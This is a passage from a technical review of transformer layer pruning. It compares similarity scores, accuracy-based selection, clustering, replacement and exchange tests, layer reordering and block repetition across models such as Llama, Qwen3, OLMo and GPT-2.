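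Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where a low BI fails to predict that a layer can be removed. Removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, fell to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues think this is a snowball effect in a real model, although they did not trace how later layers amplify layer 16's update.

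Similarity and removability can agree much more closely in other models. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) deleted every possible run of consecutive layers from three transformers that reconstruct camera positions and three-dimensional scenes from images, 3,018 deletions in all. In one of the models, VGGT-Ω, the cosine distance across a run correlated above 0.90 with the damage from deleting it. CKA had a slightly lower correlation but predicted the size of the damage better.

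The length of the runs probably explains part of the difference from the language models. The comparison includes both runs of one layer and runs of 48 layers. Longer runs tend to change the vectors more and to do more damage when removed, so any measure that grows with length would correlate with damage. The removable layers in these models are also mostly early ones, so their pattern does not apply to Llama-style models.

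### Choosing layers by measured accuracy

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring a layer by the accuracy the model loses without it. If *A* is the accuracy of the full model, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer ℓ, and *r* the accuracy of guessing, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{A - r}$$

A score of 0 means deleting the layer changes nothing, and a score of 1 means deleting it reduces the model to guessing. A negative score means the model does better without the layer.

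They used this score to remove eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, one at a time, recomputing the scores after each deletion. Each method could use the training set of the task on which they later tested it, and no method included healing. The table gives the average accuracy over eight multiple-choice benchmarks and the average time taken to choose the layers:

| How the layers were chosen | Mean accuracy | Time |
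|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 69.99% | |
| Measured accuracy | 67.49% | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity | 59.54% | 9 minutes |
| Difference in output distribution | 57.42% | 4.8 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.88% | 4.6 hours |
| At random, average of five draws | 37.5% | |

Removing layers chosen by measured accuracy lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while choosing them by cosine similarity lowered it by 10.5. But cosine similarity did better than two other methods that, like measuring accuracy, delete layers one by one and take about as long. How well trial deletion works therefore depends on what it measures. Computing time becomes an obstacle for larger models. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half the layers of Llama-3-70B by measured accuracy would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors.

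The accuracy method also depends heavily on its calibration set. When one pruned model had to serve all eight tasks, the results were:

| Calibration set | Cosine similarity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the training data from all eight tasks | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| C4 web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |

When the calibration set was the training set of a single benchmark, the accuracy method scored from 56.3% to 63.2%, while cosine similarity stayed at about 60% with every set. This consistency is the main argument for cosine similarity. If a developer doesn't know what people will use the pruned model for, a fast method with steady, mediocre results may be safer than a slow one that can do much worse. Chen and colleagues make the same argument against perplexity. But the consistency has limits, because the BI order in Qwen3-8B changed between books and mathematics problems.

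The effect of removing a layer can depend on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on code. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and lowered it by about 6% on code. Cosine similarity maps don't show these differences because they give each layer nearly the same score on both kinds of text. This may be why earlier researchers concluded from such maps that some layers are unimportant for every task.

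Removing some layers also changes how important the others are. In Mistral, layer 17 was moderately important for mathematics, but it became essential once later layers were deleted. When Hinostroza and colleagues deleted the eight layers with the lowest initial importance scores all at once, accuracy on mathematics was 0.22. When they recomputed the scores after every deletion, they removed a different set of eight and accuracy was 0.44. Deleting a layer affects only the hidden states after it, so cosine scores change little during pruning and recomputing them makes hardly any difference.

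These results also bear on the claim that reasoning needs all the layers. When the layers to remove were chosen by measured accuracy, Llama-3-8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and lost little accuracy on GSM8K after two layers were removed. Some of the immediate harm Gromov and colleagues saw may therefore come from deleting the wrong layers. The comparison is inexact because they pruned a much larger model, deleted a single block, and did not choose layers using the answers to training questions from the same task.

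### What healing changes

Hinostroza and colleagues then healed the pruned versions of Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning them on each task's training set. The table gives the average over the eight tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The random score for 25% is calculated from their results for the individual tasks:

| Layers removed | Measured accuracy | Cosine similarity | Random |
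|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

At 25% deletion, healing narrowed the gap in raw accuracy between the two methods from eight points to less than one. Hinostroza and colleagues describe even random deletion as competitive at this level, but on average it scored about 15 points lower. On MMLU, the healed random models reached 34.6%, compared with 58.8% for cosine similarity.

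The random baseline may be weak. If every layer was eligible, about 44% of random draws would have included the first or last layer, which no similarity-based method would choose. A fairer baseline would draw only from the middle layers. The healed scores also can't be compared with the unpruned model's scores, because the unpruned model wasn't fine-tuned on the tasks. In addition, the researchers used the test set to choose the best of ten training rounds.

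At 50% pruning, choosing layers by cosine similarity worked clearly better than deleting them at random and clearly worse than choosing them by measured accuracy. So the choice of layers matters most when enough is pruned that healing can't compensate, but not so much that the model fails whatever the method.

### Using the whole similarity map

The layers with the lowest BI scores are often consecutive, and deleting all of them can do far more damage than their individual scores suggest. When Yun and colleagues removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by BI and deleting one continuous block gave identical results on every test, which implies that the nine lowest-scoring layers were consecutive.

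Yun and colleagues use the cosine similarity between every pair of layers to spread the deletions out. An algorithm first groups similar layers into two, three or four clusters. Models in which distant layers are similar, such as Qwen3, get more clusters. The method then removes the layer in each cluster that is most similar to the rest of the cluster. Any further deletions come from the cluster whose remaining layers are most similar, and the first and last layers always stay.

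The results below are without healing. Perplexity is the average over three collections of text, and accuracy is the average over nine multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity unpruned | By BI | By clusters | Accuracy unpruned | By BI | By clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 13.7 | 263 | 28 | 68.1% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 12.1 | 277 | 37 | 71.2% | 50.5% | 52.8% |
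| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 8.5 | 67 | 42 | 67.8% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 14.3 | 30 | 25 | 66.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 13.9 | 358 | 51 | 69.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by cluster removed layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32, and the average perplexity over three text collections was less than a ninth of that with BI. This average exaggerates the gap because BI had a perplexity of 468 on one collection, Penn Treebank. On C4, perplexity was 89 with BI and 27 with clusters. It rose to 61 when Yun and colleagues skipped the step that takes one layer from each cluster, so spreading the deletions seems to account for much of the gain.

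Accuracy improved much less than perplexity, by five points in Qwen3-8B and by almost nothing in Llama-3.1-8B. Even with the better choice, removing a fifth of Qwen3-8B's layers lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. With nine layers removed instead of seven, perplexity rose to 152, so the method only delays the collapse. Yun and colleagues set the rule for the number of clusters using the same five models, although the rule also worked well on a sixth, Gemma-2-9B. They did not test mathematical reasoning, which declined most in Gromov and colleagues' experiments.

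### Changing the objective changes the layers

Yun and colleagues also compared their clusters with Shortened LLaMA, which chooses layers to remove by deleting them on trial and measuring perplexity. It removed layers 8 to 12, 25 and 26 from Llama-3.1-8B and reached a perplexity of 18.6, much better than the cluster method's 42. But its accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 57.2% for the cluster method. The layers that matter least for predicting text may therefore differ from those that matter least for answering questions.

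*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* examined this in three 8-billion-parameter models. It used seven search methods, from a simple ranking to a genetic algorithm, to choose seven or nine layers to remove. It ran every search twice, once to minimise perplexity on C4 and once to maximise the margin by which the model scored the right answer above wrong ones on common-sense questions.

Minimising perplexity mostly removed runs of consecutive layers in the middle and later parts of the model, while the margin objective removed more scattered layers. Elaborate searches did little better than the simple ranking, so the objective affected which layers were removed, and the resulting perplexity, more than the search method did.

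The most striking case is Qwen3-8B with nine layers removed by the simple ranking. The version chosen for perplexity had an average perplexity of 32, while the version chosen for the margin averaged 54,071, which means it could hardly predict text at all. Their average accuracies on six benchmarks were still similar, at 54.7% and 53.3%. Both had lost about 20 points from the original 74.1%, and guessing would give 37.5%. The benchmarks only test which of a few answers the model assigns a higher probability, so a model can do moderately well on them after it has lost the ability to write.

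Even among models chosen for perplexity, the searches that reached a better perplexity tended to reach a slightly worse accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and number of layers. These comparisons involve only seven models each and a single random seed. The study also changed the text and the objective at the same time, so we can't tell which of the two changed the choice of layers.

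A similarity score doesn't depend on either objective. This makes it convenient, but it also means a BI ranking can't be right for both objectives when the best layers to remove differ between them.

### Attention steps and MLP steps

A BI score for a whole layer also combines two steps that differ in how easily a model can do without them. Men and colleagues found this in the last layer of Llama-2-7B, where they deleted each step separately:

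| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention step | 7.65 |
| MLP step | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

They suggest that the last MLP is part of the read-out, which turns the hidden state into scores for the next token. This would explain why the last layer is so unlike the others on a similarity map and why deleting it hurts performance so much.

Two other papers also treat attention and MLPs separately. *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024) argues that the two do different jobs and so have different amounts of redundancy. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) tests deleting one or the other in Llama-2. It uses cosine similarity to locate the less active layers and finds the familiar pattern of similar deep layers and a distinct last layer.

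*Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Removing half of the attention steps from Llama-3-70B made it 43.4% faster and lowered its performance by only 1.8%. Removing MLP steps severely damaged its performance because the model became much worse at telling tokens apart.

They give three reasons why attention changes the hidden state so little: each head attends to only a few tokens, the tokens' vectors have become too alike for a weighted average of them to add much, and the attention outputs are small. The last reason is consistent with the drop in attention updates that Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B.

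He and colleagues also find redundant attention in models with random weights, so the redundancy comes partly from the architecture and not only from training. A researcher who scores whole layers could miss this redundancy. A layer with an idle attention step and an active MLP would have a fairly high BI, so the researcher would keep both steps even though the attention step could be removed.

### What similarity still predicts

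The results for Llama-3-8B without healing allow a rough estimate of how useful the similarity score is. Guessing would average 34.4% on the eight benchmarks and the full model scored 69.99%, a difference of 35.6 points. After losing eight layers, the model kept about 9% of that difference when the layers were chosen at random, 71% when they were chosen by cosine similarity, and 93% when they were chosen by measured accuracy. Even allowing for a weak random baseline, BI helps identify which quarter of the model is safest to remove.

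Most of that information seems to be about regions of the network. Similarity separates the first and last layers from the middle ones, and it locates the stretch of Llama-style models where deleting layers does the least harm. It is much less informative within the middle layers, as the correlations between −0.46 and −0.15 indicate, and a low score on one layer can't rule out another case like OLMo's layer 16.

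Similarity could still reduce the number of trial deletions by narrowing the list of candidates. Choosing eight of 32 layers one at a time takes 228 trial deletions, but only 100 if a researcher first limits the search to the 16 layers with the lowest BI. The trials would rule out a layer such as OLMo's layer 16, which similarity wrongly puts on the list. The trials would not find layers that the first step wrongly leaves out because they turn the hidden state a long way in a direction that the task never uses.

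## Do layers with similar hidden states compute the same function?

Layers with similar hidden states usually compute different functions. A similarity map compares the vectors that pass through the layers, and two neighbouring layers can leave those vectors almost unchanged while making unrelated updates to them. To find out whether two layers compute the same function, researchers have to alter the model, for example by replacing one layer with a copy of the other, and measure how much its predictions change.

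### What each test detects

Suppose a hidden state *x* of length 10 passes through two neighbouring layers. The first adds an update *f* and the second adds an update *g*, each of length 1 and at right angles to *x*. A researcher can delete the second layer, replace it with a copy of the first, swap the order of the two layers, or merge them into one layer by averaging their weights.

Assume for now that each layer would add the same update whether or not the other had run before it. The original output is then *x* + *f* + *g*. Deleting the second layer gives *x* + *f*, which misses *g*. Replacing it gives *x* + 2*f*, which is off by *f* − *g*. Exchanging the layers gives *x* + *g* + *f*, which is the original output. The table shows the lengths of these errors for three versions of *g*:

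| Second update | Cosine between neighbouring states | Cosine two layers apart | Error after deletion | Error after replacement | Error after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as *f* | 0.995 | 0.981 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At right angles to *f* | 0.995 | 0.990 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Opposite to *f* | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Neighbouring states are equally similar in all three rows. The cosine between states two layers apart differs slightly between rows, but in a real model the growth of the residual stream or an outlier channel could easily hide a difference of 0.01. The errors after deletion and exchange are the same in every row, so only the error after replacement distinguishes duplicate layers from unrelated ones.

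The second row is not an exotic case, given the diverse updates that *Delta Attention Residuals* found behind similar hidden states.

### Deleting and exchanging neighbours

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of deleting layers from transformers, modelled on one for image networks. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. This doesn't hold for every model, since deleting OLMo's layer 16 reduced the model's accuracy by two thirds.

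In June 2024 Lad and colleagues tested eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, as expected from the table for layers that work independently. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the computation can happen in either order, and say that this needs more testing.

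Changing the first layer ruined the model's predictions by making it spread its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions intact. GPT-2 was more robust in general, perhaps because its training used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), or because each of its layers holds fewer parameters.

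From these results and further measurements, they propose that models work in four stages:

| Stage | Position | Proposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join fragments into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build up information about each token's meaning | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
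| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way up |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it |

The ensembling stage could explain why middle layers are easy to remove even if they differ. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "-ing" from the activity of 32 neurons. Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. If many components each add some evidence for a prediction, removing one does little harm, but this doesn't mean the others hold the same evidence. The stages are a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries and measurements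 averaged over many kinds of token.

### Replacement against exchange

In a May 2026 preprint, Garcia compared replacement with exchange directly. He tested replacement on all 276 pairs of layers in the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. For each pair, he copied the weights in each direction, computed the average KL divergence from the original model, and kept the larger of the two values.

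The KL divergence was below 0.10 in 98 of the 276 pairs and below 0.05 in 18. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, at 0.036, and most pairs within layers 3 to 12 were below 0.10. Every pair that included the first or last layer was above 2.0. The preprint is inconsistent about the last layer, because it also reports that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs were below 0.10, with layers 0 and 1 as the only exception.

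A low value can mean that two layers do the same thing, or that neither does much. Comparing it with the cost of deletion helps to tell these apart. If two small updates of equal size were unrelated, replacement should produce about twice the KL divergence of deletion, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small error. If they were the same, replacement should cost almost nothing. Garcia reports deletion as a rise in perplexity, and the logarithm of that rise gives the added loss per token, which is roughly comparable to a KL divergence. These are the closest pairs he found in three models:

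| Model | Closest pair | KL after replacement | Added loss after deleting one of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 and 12 | 0.005 | 0.088 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 4 and 5 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 and 17 | 0.171 | 0.025 |

By this reading, layers 11 and 12 of Llama can largely replace each other. In Qwen, replacing a layer with a copy of a similar one is much worse than removing the layer. GPT-2 falls in between. The comparison is rough because Garcia measured the two columns on different text.

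### Which test finds removable layers?

Garcia then deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, choosing them in several ways, and measured perplexity on 5,000 words of WikiText. The table gives the rise in perplexity, with the first layer chosen in brackets:

| How the layers were chosen | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 2.5% (17) | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% (17) | 20.3% | 259.8% |
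| Random | 6.6% (10) | 17.2% | |
| CKA | 9.6% (7) | 24.3% | |
| Replacement | 11.2% (32) | 48.1% | 116.5% |

CKA did worse than a random choice. But BI, a cosine measure, picked the same layer 17 as the exchange test, so the first column is evidence against CKA, not against similarity measures in general. BI did worse than the exchange test only when Garcia removed more layers, and the exchange test's advantage there is somewhat inflated. Its figures for three and five layers come from a version limited to layers 15 to 21, while a version that spread its choices out gave 15.3% and 55.1%. In a second run, BI's figure for five layers was 137.7%, about half its figure in the first run.

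Whether one layer can replace another is a poor guide to whether either can be deleted. In the toy model in the first section, layers A and B were exact duplicates, yet the prediction needed both. Passing the exchange test doesn't guarantee that a layer can be deleted either, since an essential layer passes if its computation doesn't depend on its neighbour. Garcia acknowledges this and bases the case on the measured results.

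In Llama-3.1-8B, replacement KL was below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs, whereas none of the 102 pairs tested in Qwen3-8B was below 0.10. Exchange KL was lower than replacement KL in every Llama pair, but using it to choose which layers to prune gave no better results. With either test, the degradation was 9.2% after pruning one layer, about 40% after three and 85% after five. Pruning three random layers also caused a 40% degradation, so neither test beat chance when three layers were pruned.

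In this study, deleting the three layers selected using BI (2, 3 and 5) raised Llama's perplexity by 490%. Sakajo and colleagues had found the lowest BI scores in the instruction-tuned version of the same model at layers 24 to 27. Garcia's short prompts, of 64 tokens each, or some other detail of the calculation may explain the difference. Another group should repeat the comparison with BI before anyone relies on it.

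### How the gap changes during training

Garcia used Pythia's published checkpoints to follow the gap between the two tests throughout training. For each pair of neighbouring layers, he subtracted exchange KL from replacement KL, then averaged the results. From the first training step to the last, the average gap grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in the 410-million-parameter model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

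One interpretation is that layers specialise as they learn, so a copy of a neighbouring layer becomes a worse substitute, while swapping the two still has little effect. But the gap would grow somewhat even without specialisation, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over all tokens, so changing its layers can't move its predictions far. The gap also varies widely between pairs. The larger model had a higher average gap than the smaller one but a lower median, 0.067 against 0.148, so a few specialised pairs account for much of the growth.

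Garcia also tested whether rotary position encoding, which many recent models use to represent word order during attention, caused the gap. Switching it off in Qwen3-8B did not remove the gap, and widened it slightly in 10 of 12 pairs.

### Why averaging two layers fails

Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium, the closest pair in the model, into one layer with their average weights, and perplexity rose by 677%. Deleting layer 5 instead raised it by only 5.1%.

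Even layers that compute exactly the same function can fail this test, because many different sets of weights can produce that function. For example, an MLP could have two hidden units. Unit 1 reads the first coordinate of the input, sets it to zero if it is negative, and writes the result back to the first coordinate. Unit 2 does the same for the second coordinate. An MLP with these units in the opposite order has different weight matrices but computes the same function.

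When the two MLPs are averaged, each unit averages the two coordinates and writes half of its result to each. Both units now compute 1, and together they produce (1, 1). The merged layer therefore loses the distinction between the coordinates, which both original layers preserved.

The failure in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about whether layers 4 and 5 compute similar functions. It does show that researchers can't safely merge layers just because they score as similar on a behavioural test. Garcia notes that earlier work reported good results from merging layers in LLaMA models, so the damage may be smaller in larger networks.

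### Rearranging the whole middle of a model

Neighbouring layers are the easiest case for all these tests. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) instead disrupts whole stretches of layers, mainly in Llama-2-7B and BERT-Large. It compares the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it along unchanged.

They kept the first and last layers in place and did not retrain Llama after changing it. For Llama, they used five benchmarks, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model, and took the median. The paper gives most results as curves rather than exact numbers, but the order is clear. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

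| Change to the middle layers | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Fell quickly to the level of guessing |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them all on the same input and average their outputs | Better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than averaging |
| Run them in random order, average of 10 tries | Better than reversing |
| Average their outputs and loop the result three times | Least harm |

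Skipping middle layers damages the model less than replacing them with copies of the centre layer, which is strong evidence that the middle layers are not duplicates. Simple geometry predicts this result. Suppose nine layers each add an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Skipping all nine leaves an error of length 3, but running the centre layer nine times leaves an error of about 8.5. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that copies pushed the hidden states away from their usual region, while the similarity map kept its normal pattern when layers were skipped. They describe the middle layers as having some uniformity "but not redundancy".

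The reordering results show that a middle layer can still do something useful with input from a layer that doesn't normally precede it. Random order may work better than reverse order because it keeps some pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal flips every pair.

Looping may help because averaging the outputs of *M* layers divides every update by *M*, so one pass adds too little and more passes make up the difference. Consistent with this, the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to *M*, except when nearly all the layers ran in parallel. Sun, Pickett and colleagues instead suggest that some layers contribute only after another layer has prepared their input, and both explanations could be true.

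Scores on GSM8K and the ARC science questions fell fastest under most changes, while scores on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell more slowly. In one GSM8K problem, Llama with its middle layers averaged set up every step correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 for three times 16.50 and 142 for three times 42. This suggests that arithmetic needs several layers in a fixed order within a single forward pass.

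GSM8K also requires the model to write a long answer, in which one mistake ruins the result, so comparing it with multiple-choice tests isn't quite fair. But scores on ARC, which is multiple choice, fell steeply too. Among other models, Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Running a block of layers twice

If middle layers can process one another's output, a model might also be able to run some of them again. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, a blog post of 9 March, David Noel Ng (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with the 80-layer Qwen2-72B. He made 3,240 variants of the model, one for each possible block of consecutive layers, and each variant ran its block twice with no weights changed. He scored the variants on two quick tests, guessing the answers to hard arithmetic problems and judging the strength of people's emotions in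 short scenes.

The best variant ran layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied this to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard, where it reached first place. He gives the final scores and the relative gains, from which we can work out the scores before the change:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.6 | 80.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.3 | 58.8 |
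| MATH, hardest level | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.5 | 17.9 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories) | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| MMLU-PRO (harder exam questions) | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Average | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The 17.72% gain that Ng reports on MuSR is relative and equals about 3.6 points, and the average rose by 1.1 points. The experiment's main strength is that he chose the block without using any of these six benchmarks.

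Repeating a single middle layer almost always made Qwen2-72B worse, and the few improvements were too small to distinguish from noise. Ng's explanation is that the seven layers are like steps in a recipe, so repeating one is useless but repeating all of them gives the model another chance to refine its result. In GLM-4.7, he found a stretch of layers where repeating a block helped with arithmetic only if the block was neither too short nor too long. This fits his explanation, although he did not trace what any of the layers compute.

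His next post weakens the claim about single layers. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, and retested 397 variants on 120 arithmetic problems and 139 emotional scenes:

| Layers run twice | Added layers | Gain in arithmetic score | Gain in emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
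| 26–33 | 8 | 0.028 | 0.101 |

Layer 33 alone supplied most of the benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a sequence of layers that works only as a whole. Ng suggests that the essential unit is small and lies around layers 30 to 34.

These gains may also depend heavily on the questions. In an earlier sweep on 16 problems and 16 scenes, he repeated each layer of the same model up to eight times, and the best gain in the emotion score was 0.013. That sweep included layer 33, so the same change apparently gained at least seven times as much on the larger set. Reporting the best of several hundred variants on the same questions used to pick it also favours lucky scores.

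The posts don't give leaderboard results for other blocks of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B, so we can't tell how unusual layers 45 to 51 are. The next versions to top the leaderboard had further fine-tuning, so they are poor evidence that repetition itself helps. In smaller models, Ng found no block that helped on both of his tests. Sun, Pickett and colleagues repeated layers of Llama-2-7B two and three times and never beat the original model. So far, repetition seems to give a modest gain in a few large models.

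### What "interchangeable middle layers" means

In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), Ng argues that middle layers can be repeated because their outputs are similar enough to their inputs to be fed back in. He compared 64 sentences on eight topics in eight languages. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, sentences on the same topic in different languages tended to have more similar hidden states than sentences on different topics in the same language. The average similarities over all layers were close, at 0.902 and 0.891, but three other models showed the same pattern.

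This supports calling middle layers "interchangeable" in the limited sense that they read and write hidden states in a common format. One layer can therefore work on a state that another produced, as the reordering experiments also show. A common format does not show whether the layers do the same work on that state.

Even reordering works mostly between nearby layers. In Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that swapping two neighbouring layers produced about half the KL divergence of replacing one with the other, but for layers three apart, the KL divergence was about the same for both changes. So a bright block on a similarity map may mark a region where neighbouring layers can be swapped, but it doesn't show that one layer can replace another. Replacement worked well for most neighbouring pairs in Llama-3.1-8B but for none of the tested pairs in Qwen3-8B.
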